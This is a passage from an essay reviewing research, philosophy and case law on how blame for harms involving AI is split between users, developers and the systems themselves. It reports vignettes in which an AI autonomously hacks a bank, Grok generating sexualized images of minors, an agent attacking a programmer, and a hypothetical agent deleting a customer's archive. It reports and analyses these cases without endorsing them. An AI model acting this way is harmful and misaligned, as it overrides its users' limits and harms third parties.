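| The user asks for money and the AI chooses to hack | 50.9 | 79.5 |
| The user talks about his political ambitions and the AI decides to seek money and influence | 48.0 | 78.1 |
| The AI orders the hacking and a human does it | 84.4 | 56.3 |
| The AI asks for money and a human chooses to hack | 92.7 | 27.4 |

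Participants saw the AI as the main cause when the user set only the goal, and the user as the main cause when the user also set the means. The standardized gaps, 0.69 and 0.52 respectively, are medium-sized. Letting the AI choose the goal as well made no significant difference. Participants seem to have cared about who chose the crime, and further autonomy added little. Still, a man who had only talked about wanting to fund a campaign received 48 points out of 100.

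These stories differ in more than autonomy. A user who asks only for money has done nothing wrong, so participants may have picked the AI because it alone broke a rule. *Who's to Blame?*, by Meier, Wylie and Laham, found that people blamed whoever had broken a rule, whether human or machine, in three studies with 628 people that used stories about driving, medicine and military decisions.

Rule-breaking can't explain judgements of the story in which the user orders the hacking, because both parties break the law and the AI is closer to the theft. Participants named the one who gave the order, whereas in earlier research with two human characters people usually named the one who carried out the act. Carro and Lagnado suggest that participants saw a person, but not the AI, as free to refuse. This would fit Hart and Honoré's view that people single out free and deliberate acts as causes. It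 would also explain why a human who hacked under orders scored 84.4 and an AI that did the same scored 62.2.

When the user ordered the hacking, participants recognized that the theft needed both parties, rating the loss about equally unlikely without him (24 out of 100) and without the AI (22). Yet they rated him 20 points higher than the AI as a cause and 39 points higher for blame.

### Adding a developer and taking the AI apart

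The fourth study added the system's developer to the stories. In the story where the user orders the hacking, the developer's security tests had shown that the AI could attack banks, and the developer released it anyway to beat its competitors. In the story where the AI chooses to hack, the developer had skipped the tests and the user had left the system unsupervised.

Participants rated the developer as highly causal in both stories, about level with the user when the user ordered the crime and about level with the AI when he did not. It made little difference whether the developer had ignored the tests or never run them. Adding the developer hardly changed the AI's ratings but apparently drew responsibility away from the user, whose ratings fell, especially where he had asked only for money. This drop is odd because leaving the system unsupervised gave the user an extra fault.

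In the last study, the researchers described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the theft and an "agentic tool" that carried it out, but changed nothing else about the event. This made little difference when the user had ordered the hacking. When he had asked only for money, participants rated the tool 78.4 for cause, almost the same as the whole system had received, and the language model 68.7. The user's rating dropped from 50.9 to 25.0.

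Participants rated each party on its own scale, so they could have raised one rating without lowering another. Carro and Lagnado think people divide responsibility among all the parties a story mentions. If so, a company that describes its product as a chain of separate components may make everyone else in the story look less important.

### Assistants that people call tools

Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023), in *Intelligence brings responsibility*, tested a much more limited system than the AI in the bank story. It was a driving assistant that could only warn the driver, by voice or by vibrating the steering wheel. They varied whether the assistant was active and whether the car crashed, and 746 people rated responsibility on a scale from −100 to 100.

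In the stories with a crash, the AI assistant's rating was 47 points higher when it had been active, and the driver's was 28 points lower. When the driver avoided the crash, the assistant's rating was 137 points higher when it had been active, and the driver's was 43 points lower. Participants gave an active assistant about as much credit as the driver for avoiding a crash, but held it much less responsible than the driver when one happened. Whether the assistant spoke or vibrated made no difference. In every version, participants strongly agreed that the assistant was a tool.

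A separate group of 194 people read the crash story with the AI label removed, so the same warnings came from an ordinary device. The device's rating was 14 points lower when it had been active, but this difference was not significant in the main analysis. So calling the device AI clearly changed how people judged it. The evidence that the label also lowers the driver's rating is weaker, because that rating fell by 17 points even with the ordinary device, compared with 28 with the AI. The two groups were also in separate studies, so other differences between them could have contributed.

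Asking people whether an AI system is a tool or an actor is thus a poor way to find out whom they will hold responsible. Participants in Longin and colleagues' study called the AI system a tool but still gave it some of the responsibility, which they did not do for a mechanical tool.

The way researchers ask for ratings also affects the answers. In experiments by Minjoo Joo, summarized in Scimex's *We're more likely to blame AI for moral misdeeds*, people who saw an AI as having a human-like mind blamed the company behind it less if they had to divide the blame between the parties. When they rated each party separately, seeing the AI this way didn't reduce the company's blame. A poll question such as "who is most to blame?" will therefore tend to make it look as if blaming the AI excuses the company, whether or not people believe it does.

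Research on other settings is divided on whether people blame machines more or less than humans. Carro and Lagnado cite studies in which people blamed automated vehicles more than human drivers, and a 2025 study in which people judged an AI and a human about equally in a mental health case. In a 2021 study about farming, people blamed a robot less than they blamed a person or a company for the same decision.

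### Making the AI the subject of the sentence

Research on how grammar affects blame predates chatbots. The psychologists Fausey and Boroditsky had people read about a woman reaching for a napkin at dinner. Some read that she "toppled the candle", and others that "the candle toppled". The first group blamed her more and thought she should pay more for the damage. Another team replicated the result in 2022.

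Petersen and Almor (2025), in *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, applied the idea to a fictional medical chatbot called Dr. A.I., whose advice about a cold put several people in hospital and killed one. In one version, the chatbot "made an error when it recommended a dangerous home cure". In the other, a recommendation "was generated by Dr A.I.", and the company was more often the grammatical subject. After excluding people who did not finish or remember the story, the researchers had ratings from 122 students of how responsible the AI, the company and the patients were, on a scale from 1 to 100.

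On average, the wording made almost no difference. The AI's average responsibility rating was 49.9 when it was the grammatical subject and 49.1 when it was not, while the company's ratings were 72.1 and 69.3. Effects appeared only in statistical models that accounted for people's self-reported experience with AI. In these models, less experienced students held the AI more responsible when it was the subject. Students also held the company less responsible when the AI was the subject, and this difference was larger among more experienced students.

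The finding about the company is the most important for public debate, since it suggests that familiarity with AI does not protect readers from the influence of wording. It is also the least certain, because the raw averages lean slightly the other way. The sample was small, half the students rated their experience at 10 out of 100 or lower, and the two stories differed in more than grammar. For instance, only one mentions an "error", which invites blame by itself. Petersen (2025), whose dissertation *Anthropomorphism in Language and Thought* added eye-tracking, found more support for an effect on judgements of the AI. Wording that made AI the agent could increase its perceived responsibility for both good and bad outcomes, and it made sentences pairing AI with verbs normally used for living things easier to read.

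A larger study found almost no effect from human-like wording. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026), 718 Americans read seven or eight pages about language models or recommendation systems, written either with or without such wording. For example, recommender systems were "strongly influencing" what people buy in the human-like version, while in the other version "companies use them to strongly influence" it. Before and after reading, participants ranked the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI by responsibility for various harms, and answered questions about jobs, safety testing and loss of control.

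The researchers used Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit two hypotheses and so can support the conclusion that an effect is absent or very small. With both technologies combined, the evidence favoured no meaningful effect of wording on 12 of the 13 outcomes and was inconclusive on the other. To check that a single reading could change views, the researchers had 97 other people read articles warning of catastrophe, and these readers came away with a worse opinion of AI's effect on society and of safety testing.

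Even the warnings of catastrophe did not change how people ranked users and developers for responsibility. The check therefore shows that the experiment could detect changes in general attitudes to AI, but not shifts in blame. Ranking three parties is also a coarse measure, since someone can become much less angry with a company and still rank it first. Participants read general descriptions of a technology and then judged unrelated incidents, whereas the students in the experiment on Dr. A.I. read differently worded accounts of the incident they were judging. Both results could be right if wording matters mainly when it describes the event being judged. Nobody has yet tested that with a sample as large as Hou and colleagues'.

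### How often journalists write this way

If wording does have a small effect, its importance depends on how common such wording is. *Iowa State University researchers dive into language that humanizes AI systems* (Draisey, 2026) reports that Jo Mackiewicz and her colleagues searched more than 20 billion words of news from 20 countries for sentences that paired "AI" or "ChatGPT" with a mental verb such as "learns", "means" or "knows". They expected to find many but found few, and some of those were harmless in context. For example, "AI needs electricity" no more treats the system as a person than "the car needs petrol" does.

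Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* gives a different impression, with headlines that describe AI as if it can "lie", "scheme" or "want" things. Such headlines may be memorable because they are unusual. A count of mental verbs like Mackiewicz's would also miss "AI cut 4,000 jobs at Salesforce", which has no mental verb but presents AI, rather than the company, as making the cuts. *An Alien in the Newsroom* (2024) is more relevant to causal accounts because its index, applied to 1,682 headlines from ten newspapers, covers how far they present AI as autonomous, opaque and independent of humans.

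### The Grok "apology"

On 28 December 2025, Grok, the chatbot built into X, generated and posted a sexualized image of two young girls at a user's request. Over the next few days, several news organizations reported that Grok had apologized. In *Grok Can't Apologize. Grok Isn't Sentient*, the journalist Parker Molloy collected their headlines, including Newsweek's "Elon Musk's Grok Apologizes After Generating Sexual Image of Young Girls" and one from Reuters that began "Grok says".

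| Date | Statement | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2026 | "I deeply regret an incident" | Grok, after a user asked for "a heartfelt apology note" |
| 2 January | "Deal with it." | Grok, after a user asked for "a defiant non-apology" |
| Early January | "Legacy Media Lies" | Automatic reply from xAI, Grok's maker, to journalists |
| 3 January | Warning that users who request illegal material risk suspension and legal consequences | X Safety, an official account of the platform |

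Techdirt's *Journalistic Malpractice* (2026) pointed out that most reports left out the user's request. Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids* (2026) mentioned the request on 2 January, but opened by stating that the chatbot had "admitted" to generating the images. IBTimes UK's *Grok Issues Apologies After Generating Sexualised Images of Minors, Admitting 'Safeguard Failures'* dated the apology to 28 December, the day the image appeared. Reuters later changed its headline. Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026) reported the warning to users, which contained no apology for what Grok could do.

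The mistake had practical consequences because the text the user had requested included a claim that xAI was "reviewing to prevent future issues". A reader could reasonably have concluded that the company had admitted a fault and was fixing it. But anyone could get the opposite text by asking for it, so neither reply was evidence of what xAI knew or intended. Several days later, WIRED counted at least 90 images of women in swimsuits or various stages of undress that Grok had published in under five minutes.

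Molloy calls such wording "a gift to tech companies", because the chatbot seems to take responsibility while executives answer no questions. Lorenz (2026), in *Is anyone going to take accountability for this?*, compares it to quoting headlines from Google's search results as Google's official response. She also quotes the technology journalist Casey Newton, who had some sympathy for reporters who had nothing else to print after the company rebuffed them.

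The critics are right about accountability. An apology commits somebody to explaining a harm and putting it right, and nobody at xAI had made that commitment. Some critics also argue that only people belong in the causal account because Grok is not sentient, but that does not follow. Grok's output affected what appeared on X, and a researcher would want to know why it complied with requests that other chatbots refuse. The problem with Newsweek's wording was "apologizes", since "generating" was accurate.

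Readers also can't tell from a headline's wording who is speaking. In July 2025, NewsNation's *Grok issues apology after antisemitic posts controversy* used almost the same words for a statement that xAI itself had written. In it, the company apologized for the chatbot's posts and blamed a software update.

It is unknown whether the January headlines moved blame away from xAI, because nobody compared people who read them with people who read an accurate version. Officials still pursued the company, and in November 2026 Oregon and Virginia sued the companies behind Grok. *Elon Musk's SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images* (Silverman, 2026) reports that Oregon's attorney general accused them of having "knowingly designed a product" without necessary safeguards, while the company blamed people who had deliberately got around its protections, and neither side blamed the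 chatbot.

### Selecting a cause and finding one

The experiments give participants facts that investigators of real cases usually have to establish. Participants in the bank studies were told that the AI "took the initiative" and decided "autonomously". By contrast, in the case of MJ Rathbun, the agent that attacked a volunteer programmer in a post, the only evidence about its instructions comes from its anonymous operator. Phrases like "took the initiative" also make the AI the subject of active verbs, so the bank studies changed the facts and the wording together. An experiment that kept the facts the same but described them in the language of tools might find smaller gaps.

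Most participants were students or paid online volunteers, nearly all from English-speaking countries, and they rated strangers in a few minutes with nothing at stake. A juror hears evidence from both sides, argues with other jurors and has to apply legal rules on liability. A blame rating of 80 is a reaction to a story and does not predict the damages a court would award.

Even with better samples and more realistic stories, the ratings would not be evidence of what caused a loss. When Carro and Lagnado described the AI as two components, the user's causal rating halved, although he had typed the same request and the same money had disappeared. The number of components in the description can't change whether his request contributed to the theft, just as a label that mentions AI can't change whether a device's warning helped a driver avoid a crash.

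People also tend to see agency where there is none. *Rethinking personhood and agency* (2026), a conceptual paper in psychology, cites a 1944 experiment by Heider and Simmel in which viewers saw intentions in the movements of abstract shapes. The paper distinguishes the agency people attribute to AI from any agency AI may have, and limits psychology to studying the attribution.

The ratings are evidence about attribution. They help predict whom the public will want to punish or regulate after an incident, and help explain why a company might prefer one description of its product to another. Researchers studying public opinion should therefore treat them as an outcome to explain, but those studying the incident itself need evidence of what changed when one factor changed. After X restricted Grok in January 2026, The New York Times (2026) found that the chatbot largely ignored requests on X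 to put women in bikinis, though it still produced images of them in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The restrictions did not cover Grok's own app and website, where users could still generate sexual images in private. Whatever readers had concluded from headlines, this comparison identifies the company's settings as a cause of what users could produce.

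## Accountability gaps when an AI system stands between people and a harm

After Grok published sexualized images of women and children, Oregon and Virginia could sue the companies behind it. Some philosophers expect other AI systems to leave responsibility gaps, in which it would be unfair to blame anyone. Critics reply that somebody is usually at fault, but that large organizations and easily blamed machines make that person hard to find. The Australian government's Robodebt scheme and the Dutch government's childcare benefits scheme are a good test of this disagreement because official inquiries later worked out who had known what.

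### Why a learning machine might leave nobody to blame

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, introduced the term with an argument that starts from ordinary objects. People who burn down their house while using a candle properly are responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. Responsibility follows control. A manufacturer who specifies what a device will do hands control of it to the user, who accepts responsibility by using it as specified. The rest of the argument has five steps:

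1. It is fair to hold people responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and could have chosen to act differently.
2. A machine that keeps learning while in use changes the rules it acts on, drawing on experience that its maker did not supply.
3. The maker and the operator therefore can't fully predict or control what it does.
4. So it is unfair to hold them responsible for some of its actions.
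5. Society will not give up such machines, because simpler ones can't do the same work, so some harms will have no responsible party.

One of Matthias's examples is a group of lifts in an office tower that learn traffic patterns by trial and error. During a week-long conference on the 34th floor, they might learn to wait there when idle. If they leave an executive stranded for half an hour and the company loses a lot of money because of a missed meeting, the manufacturer can reply that the lifts had changed their own settings since installation and that learning by trial and error cannot avoid errors.

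The fourth step is the weakest. The manufacturer could not have foreseen this particular wait, but knew that the lifts would sometimes leave people waiting. Matthias replies in a footnote that a statistic, such as 97 per cent of lifts running close to their best performance, is no guarantee against a given failure. That is a fair answer to the question of who could have prevented this delay, but a poor one to the question of who accepted the risk. Matthias also concedes that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning, and much of the later debate is about how far that concession extends.

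The second step fits current AI imperfectly, since many language models stop learning once training ends. But their output is still hard to predict, so the third step can hold without the second. Matthias told The Irish Times (2023) that the problem still had no accepted solution and that people had since adopted more and more AI that "works in ways that we cannot predict".

### Four gaps and the wish to punish

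Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that Matthias described only one of four problems.

| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone whom it is fair to blame | A self-driving car has an avoidable crash that no individual could have predicted or prevented |
| Moral accountability | People's ability to explain their reasons to one another | A doctor can't tell a patient why an AI system produced a diagnosis |
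| Public accountability | Officials' explanation of their decisions to citizens | A government relies on a private company's software, and the company keeps its workings secret |
| Active responsibility | People's awareness of their duty to prevent harm, and the ability and will to fulfil it | A manager sincerely believes that a product's effect on privacy is somebody else's concern |

These gaps come from trade secrecy, outsourcing and poor training as well as from learning systems, and those other sources would remain even if engineers could explain every output. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe how software moved discretion in public agencies from caseworkers, whom citizens could meet, to programmers and data analysts, whom they never see. Companies and bureaucracies produced culpability gaps long before AI, because each person contributed too little to deserve the blame for the result.

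Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call Matthias a "fatalist" for treating the gap as new and intractable. They are equally critical of "deflationists" such as Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, who compare AI to bridges. A bridge occasionally collapses through nobody's fault, and society accepts this if the engineers made it as safe as they could. The comparison assumes that people know what reasonable care requires. Engineers have long-established standards for bridges, but people still dispute what counts as enough care with a system whose behaviour depends on its manufacturer, programmers and users together.

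Danaher, in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, separates compensation from punishment. Compensation is the easier problem. A law can make manufacturers pay for damage whether or not they were careless, or an insurance fund can pay the victims. Punishment is harder to reassign because most people want it to fall on someone who deserves it. Danaher's argument goes like this:

1. When an agent causes harm, people look for someone to punish, either that agent or whoever is responsible for it.
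2. Robots will cause more and more harm as people give them more to do.
3. People will therefore want to punish the robots or those who made them.
4. Neither will usually deserve it. Robots lack the mental capacities that blame requires, and their makers will often have neither intended the harm nor recklessly ignored the risk.
5. If people want to punish someone and nobody deserves it, there is a gap.
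6. More use of robots will therefore produce what Danaher calls a retribution gap.

Experiments provide decent evidence for the first premise. People punish those who break a group's rules even when doing so leaves the punishers worse off, and they match the punishment more to the wrongdoing than to what would deter future offences. The fourth premise depends on which kinds of fault deserve punishment. Danaher thinks that intention, recklessness and gross negligence do and that ordinary carelessness does not. He adds that large teams build robots, so whatever blame their makers deserve may be divided among too many people to match the harm.

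One remedy would be to make executives answer for their robots as commanders answer for their troops. Danaher mentions the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita, whom the Americans executed for his soldiers' crimes in the Philippines, although communications had broken down and he allegedly did not know about the crimes. Such a rule would make companies more careful about what they release, but it could punish people who do not deserve it. Danaher worries more about scapegoating, in which a frustrated public punishes whoever is available. Companies could even make robots look human so that the robots attract the blame. This might not be difficult, since participants in the bank-hacking experiments blamed the AI heavily when it had chosen the crime.

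### Which premise each critic rejects

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum gave a different explanation of why nobody answers for harms that involve computers. She returned to it with Cooper, Laufer and colleagues in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022). Following Joel Feinberg, Nissenbaum holds that people are to blame for a harm if they caused it and their action was faulty. Four barriers hide one or both of these facts. So many people contribute to a computer system that it is hard to tell who caused the harm. Programmers call their mistakes "bugs", as if errors occurred naturally. People blame the computer. And software companies claim ownership of their products while disclaiming liability for them.

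On this account, Matthias's conclusion that nobody is responsible is usually wrong. People are responsible, but others can't identify them or hold them to account. AI makes both harder. For example, a hospital's diagnostic tool might combine one company's general model, a second company's adjustments and a third party's data, with no one tracking all the changes. Cooper and colleagues regard tracing a harm through such a chain as a technical challenge that people can address.

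"Accountability in an Algorithmic Society" acknowledges that "bugs" have become a more plausible excuse since Nissenbaum wrote about them in 1996. Even a carefully built model makes mistakes, so the developers of a skin-cancer detector that is right 94 per cent of the time can describe any wrong diagnosis as expected. That is reasonable up to the promised error rate. If accuracy then falls because the developers stopped checking the model against new patients, the same excuse hides a fault. Acceptable excuses also change over time, because an error that was unavoidable before a testing method existed may be careless afterwards.

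Nissenbaum doubts that responsibility has disappeared, while Tigard's *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) rejects the idea that the conditions for responsibility are fixed. Matthias's first step treats knowledge and control as requirements that a new technology either meets or fails. Tigard argues that moral responsibility is a flexible process that can accommodate new technologies, so they do not in themselves create a gap.

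People do revise these practices, for example by making employers pay for their staff's mistakes at work. But extending responsibility to more of the people around a machine is very different from extending it to the machine itself. Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, explain why holding the machine responsible is difficult. Accountability works on officials because they mind losing their rank, income or freedom. An AI system has no comparable stake, so "punishing" it would do little for a victim beyond prompting somebody to repair it.

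Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, accepts that AI systems can be unpredictable but denies that their autonomy excuses carelessness, recklessness or malice by the people who use them. In his example, an engineer who sends out an autonomous vehicle she can neither control nor predict, without trying to reduce the risks, is clearly to blame when it injures bystanders. That leaves only cases in which everyone took proper care, and in those cases nobody would be to blame for an accident with an ordinary machine either. Königs asks what conduct would be blameworthy with an ordinary machine but blameless with an autonomous one, and finds that those who believe in responsibility gaps have not identified any.

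This is the most effective reply to Matthias because it challenges the inference from "could not predict this" to "is not responsible for this". It also applies to MJ Rathbun's attack on Shambaugh. Even if nobody ordered the attack, the operator is to blame if leaving the agent unsupervised was careless, given what people knew about such agents at the time.

Königs allows that responsibility gaps may exist but argues that they would be less troubling than people fear. He sets aside the problem of many hands, which Nissenbaum treats as a major source of such gaps, as do Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, so his argument is a weaker answer to them. Part of the disagreement is about what the term means. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) compares the existing definitions, finds the concept defective and proposes replacing it with two more precise ones.

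### When blame lands on the wrong party

In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which the person nearest an automated system is blamed for a failure they had little control over. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers, and a person who absorbs the blame can similarly protect the system and the company that built it. One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked its speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots stalled the plane. They did make mistakes, but automation had left them with little practice in flying by hand at high altitude, and they had to take over when the speed readings were unreliable.

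A similar dispute followed the death of Elaine Herzberg, who was struck by a self-driving Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. The car's software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was looking at a phone. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable and charged Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of probation. Federal safety investigators named the driver's inattention as the probable cause, but they also criticized Uber for assessing risks poorly and for failing to supervise its drivers or guard against the boredom of monitoring an automated car. Although Vasquez was at fault, she had the least say over how the test worked and was the only one to receive a criminal penalty.

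An organization can also obscure its own responsibility for the results of a decision by giving a system power over it and presenting the system as neutral or reliable. Alan Rubel, Clinton Castro and Adam Pham (2019) call this agency laundering. Houston's school district, for example, rated teachers with a private company's software. Teachers could not check their scores because the formula was secret, yet the district had chosen the software and decided what the scores would count for.

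An organization that relies on software is laundering accountability only if it hides its own part in the harm. Unlike the "agency washing" that Timaite and Castelle warn about, laundering does not require anyone to believe that the system is an agent. A dull formula may even hide the organization's part better than a chatbot with a name, because people tend to mistake the formula's output for a measurement.

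### Robodebt and the Dutch benefits scandal

Robodebt, which ran from 2015 to 2019, was a scheme for recovering welfare payments that the Australian government believed it had overpaid. The software took a person's annual income from tax records and spread it evenly over the year. Suppose a woman claimed benefits while out of work for 13 fortnights, then earned A$2,000 a fortnight for the other 13. The calculation was

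13 × $2,000 ÷ 26 = $1,000 a fortnight.

She had truthfully reported no income while on benefits, but the calculation assigned $1,000 of income to each of those fortnights. Unless she could produce payslips or bank statements, sometimes from years earlier, the government sent her a debt notice. The Federal Court judge who approved a settlement in 2021 found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people. Catherine Holmes, who led a royal commission into the scheme, described it in 2023 as "neither fair nor legal".

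The Dutch case concerned parents who received childcare benefits. From 2013 the tax authority's benefits department used a self-learning model to choose which applications staff should check for fraud or error, and for a time one of its inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. According to Amnesty International, the staff who checked an application saw that it had a high score but not why. Parents who could not document part of their costs often had to repay the whole year's benefit, which could come to tens of thousands of euros. The government has since recognized more than 40,000 parents as victims. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee published its findings as *Unprecedented Injustice*.

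| | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Who designed it | Officials at the Department of Human Services | Tax authority staff, who built the risk model; ministers and parliament, who wrote the strict benefits law |
| Who approved it | Cabinet in 2015, on a proposal that Scott Morrison brought as social services minister | Parliament, which passed the law; ministers, who stepped up the fight against fraud in 2013 |
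| Who ran it | The Department of Human Services | The tax authority's benefits department |
| Who received warnings | Both departments involved, from government lawyers in 2014; Human Services again, from tribunal rulings in 2017; Social Services again, from an outside law firm in 2018 | The benefits department, from its own legal adviser, Sandra Palmen, in March 2017; the government, from the National Ombudsman that August |

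Matthias's argument does not apply to Robodebt because the software did not learn and always produced the same debt from the same figures. Lawyers at the Department of Social Services had objected to the method before the scheme began, but the proposal that reached cabinet stated that no change in the law was necessary. Holmes found that Morrison had failed to ask why the legal warning had disappeared, which left cabinet with misleading information. Morrison rejects this finding.

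The people who ran Robodebt had knowledge and control, but public accountability was missing. People who received debts had to disprove them and often struggled to reach anyone who could explain the calculations. When a tribunal member ruled against the method in 2017, the department did not appeal, and few people learned of the ruling because it was unpublished. Ministers insisted that the system was working, which comes close to agency laundering. The trouble came from a rule that a clerk could have applied with a calculator, though the scheme's nickname suggests a robot.

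Enforcement was late and uneven. Victims got refunds and some compensation. In 2024 a public service inquiry concluded that 12 current and former officials had broken the code of conduct 97 times, but those who had already left could not lose rank or pay.

The Dutch case is a better test because the model did learn. Staff could not have predicted which application would get a high score, but that does not excuse their choice of the model's inputs, which included citizenship. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found that the department's use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory.

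Counterfactuals help to show how much the model contributed. If the department had picked applications at random, it would have checked different parents, but those with missing receipts would still have lost a year's benefit. If it had kept the model but reclaimed only the costs that parents could not document, it would have checked the same parents but ruined few of them. The model therefore helps to explain which parents were harmed, and the all-or-nothing rule explains how severely. This is an inference from how the scheme worked, since nobody tested either change. It fits the best-known group of cases, in which a fraud team, without needing an algorithm, stopped the benefits of about 300 families because they used a particular childcare agency.

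The parliamentary committee blamed officials, ministers, parliament and the courts, which had upheld the strict reading of the law until 2019. With so many parties at fault, each could point to another. The government resigned in January 2021, but Mark Rutte remained prime minister after the election that followed. Prosecutors declined to open a criminal investigation into the tax authority. The data protection authority fined it €2.75 million, which one public body paid to another. Many victims wanted individuals punished, but that did not happen. This looks like Danaher's retribution gap but has a different cause. In his version nobody deserves punishment, whereas here an official inquiry had identified many people who had done wrong.

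Schmitz and Bryson use the term "ethics sinks" for arrangements in which responsibility is lost, and they attribute them to how people design technology and institutions. Civil servants traditionally follow the rules in exchange for carrying little personal blame for the results. This bargain protects the public only if somebody above them answers for the rules, and in both countries those people ignored warnings. Schmitz and Bryson recommend that agencies have clear lines of human accountability, employ staff who can check that a system works correctly, and avoid AI where it would undermine their legitimacy. If Australia had required an official to verify and sign each debt notice, many would never have gone out, but the scheme was attractive partly because it saved labour.

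These cases can't show that true responsibility gaps never occur. They became scandals because so much went wrong, and inquiries that look for fault tend to find it. Testing Königs's argument would require a case in which a system caused harm even though its makers had built, tested and monitored it with care.

### From being a cause to being at fault

Matthias concludes that the errors of learning machines belong to "the machine itself and not to its designer or operator". The machine may cause these errors, but it does not follow that its designer or operator did not cause them too, because an outcome can have several causes. When lifts that learn keep an executive waiting, the lifts' learning and the manufacturer's decision to sell them both contribute to the wait.

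A drunk driver who injures a pedestrian causes the injury, deserves the blame for it and has to pay compensation. Danaher points out that these three things usually go together when a person does harm but not when a robot does. Nissenbaum compares blaming a computer to blaming the bullet in a shooting, since the bullet plays a causal role but has no intentions. Unlike bullets, current AI systems have behaviour that needs explaining, but that does not make them able to answer for it.

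An accountability gap therefore appears when people not only call an AI system an actor but also assume that an outcome has one real cause, which must be the party at fault. They stop looking once they have named the system, and since the system can't answer for the harm, nobody is held accountable. This assumption seems common, since people's ratings of blame stayed close to their ratings of cause in the opening bank-hacking study. The word "actor" can encourage it, particularly among people who think of an agent as something they can hold to account. A researcher who uses the word in its causal sense should say so, and ask separately who chose the system, who knew about the danger and who could have stopped it.

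Calling the system a tool is also risky, because it is natural to hold a tool's user responsible for everything the tool does. If the Uber car was only a tool, that user was Vasquez. Treating the car as an actor leads an investigator to ask why it tracked a woman for more than five seconds without braking, and then to look at the engineers and managers at Uber. *The Digital Gorilla* argues similarly that, in AI policy, inherited categories such as "product" or "platform" can hide concentrated power until it is too late to change a system's design.

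A real accountability gap would remain if everyone took reasonable care and a system still did harm that nobody could have foreseen. The gap would exist whether researchers called the system an actor or a tool, because it depends on what people knew and could control. Victims would still need help, and insurance or a rule that makes manufacturers pay regardless of fault could provide it without any claim that someone deserved punishment.

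## Law and policy: what follows from describing AI as an actor or a tool

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, used a chatbot on Air Canada's website while looking for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The chatbot replied that people who had already travelled could claim the airline's reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Another page of the website correctly stated that Air Canada accepted no claims after travel. Moffatt applied for the refund after flying but did not get it. Air Canada tried to avoid paying for the chatbot's mistake in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), decided by the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims in British Columbia.

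Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including the chatbot, but did not explain why. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, summed this up as suggesting that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". A BBC article later presented Rivers's phrase as the airline's own words, and the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis for state legislators, repeats the article's account.

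Moffatt had to prove that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that its statement was misleading and careless, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. Rivers accepted all of this, finding that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and that customers had no reason to know that one part of the website was less reliable than another. Air Canada had to pay Moffatt the difference between what the flights cost and the lower fare, C$650.88, plus interest and fees.

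Rivers reached this result without knowing what kind of chatbot it was, because Air Canada supplied no information about it. Rivers treated information on a static page and in a chat the same for liability, but the difference matters for a causal account because the page was right and the chatbot was wrong. If the chatbot had answered correctly, Moffatt could presumably have asked for the lower fare before flying.

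Calling the chatbot an agent would not have helped the airline much. Employers generally have to pay for the mistakes their staff make while serving customers, so Air Canada would probably have owed the same money if a call-centre worker had given the same answer. In the legal commentary *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, Sookman (2024) treats the decision as reaffirming an established principle. The decision is a weak precedent because small-claims decisions do not bind the courts, neither side seems to have had a lawyer, and the airline failed to produce the contract terms it relied on.

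### Rules that settle responsibility in advance

California has since ruled out the argument that Rivers attributed to the airline. Under *Civil Code section 1714.46*, added by AB 316, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue that it "autonomously caused the harm". LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025) records a final Assembly vote of 78 to 0, and EPIC's *California Tech Legislation Roundup* gives the effective date as 1 January 2026.

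The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) explains the worry behind the bill. Courts usually decide liability by what a defendant could have foreseen, but machine-learning systems can behave in ways their developers and deployers could not foresee. The California Senate Judiciary Committee knew of no defendant who had won by blaming an autonomous AI, so the law is a precaution. The business groups TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce objected that it might also exclude legitimate evidence about what caused a harm. The California Legislature's *AB 316* notes that amendments in September 2025 clarified which defences and evidence remained available.

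Suppose a photo-storage company uses an AI agent to tidy its servers, and the agent deletes a customer's archive. California's statute would bar the company from arguing in its defence that the agent acted on its own. The company could still argue that a fire had destroyed the files first, that the customer had asked for the deletion, or that nobody could have foreseen what the agent would do. The customer would still have to prove carelessness or some other ground for liability. The foreseeability argument is hard to separate from the barred defence, because an agent that acts autonomously is also likely to surprise people. A responsibility gap of the kind Matthias described could therefore reappear as a dispute about foreseeability.

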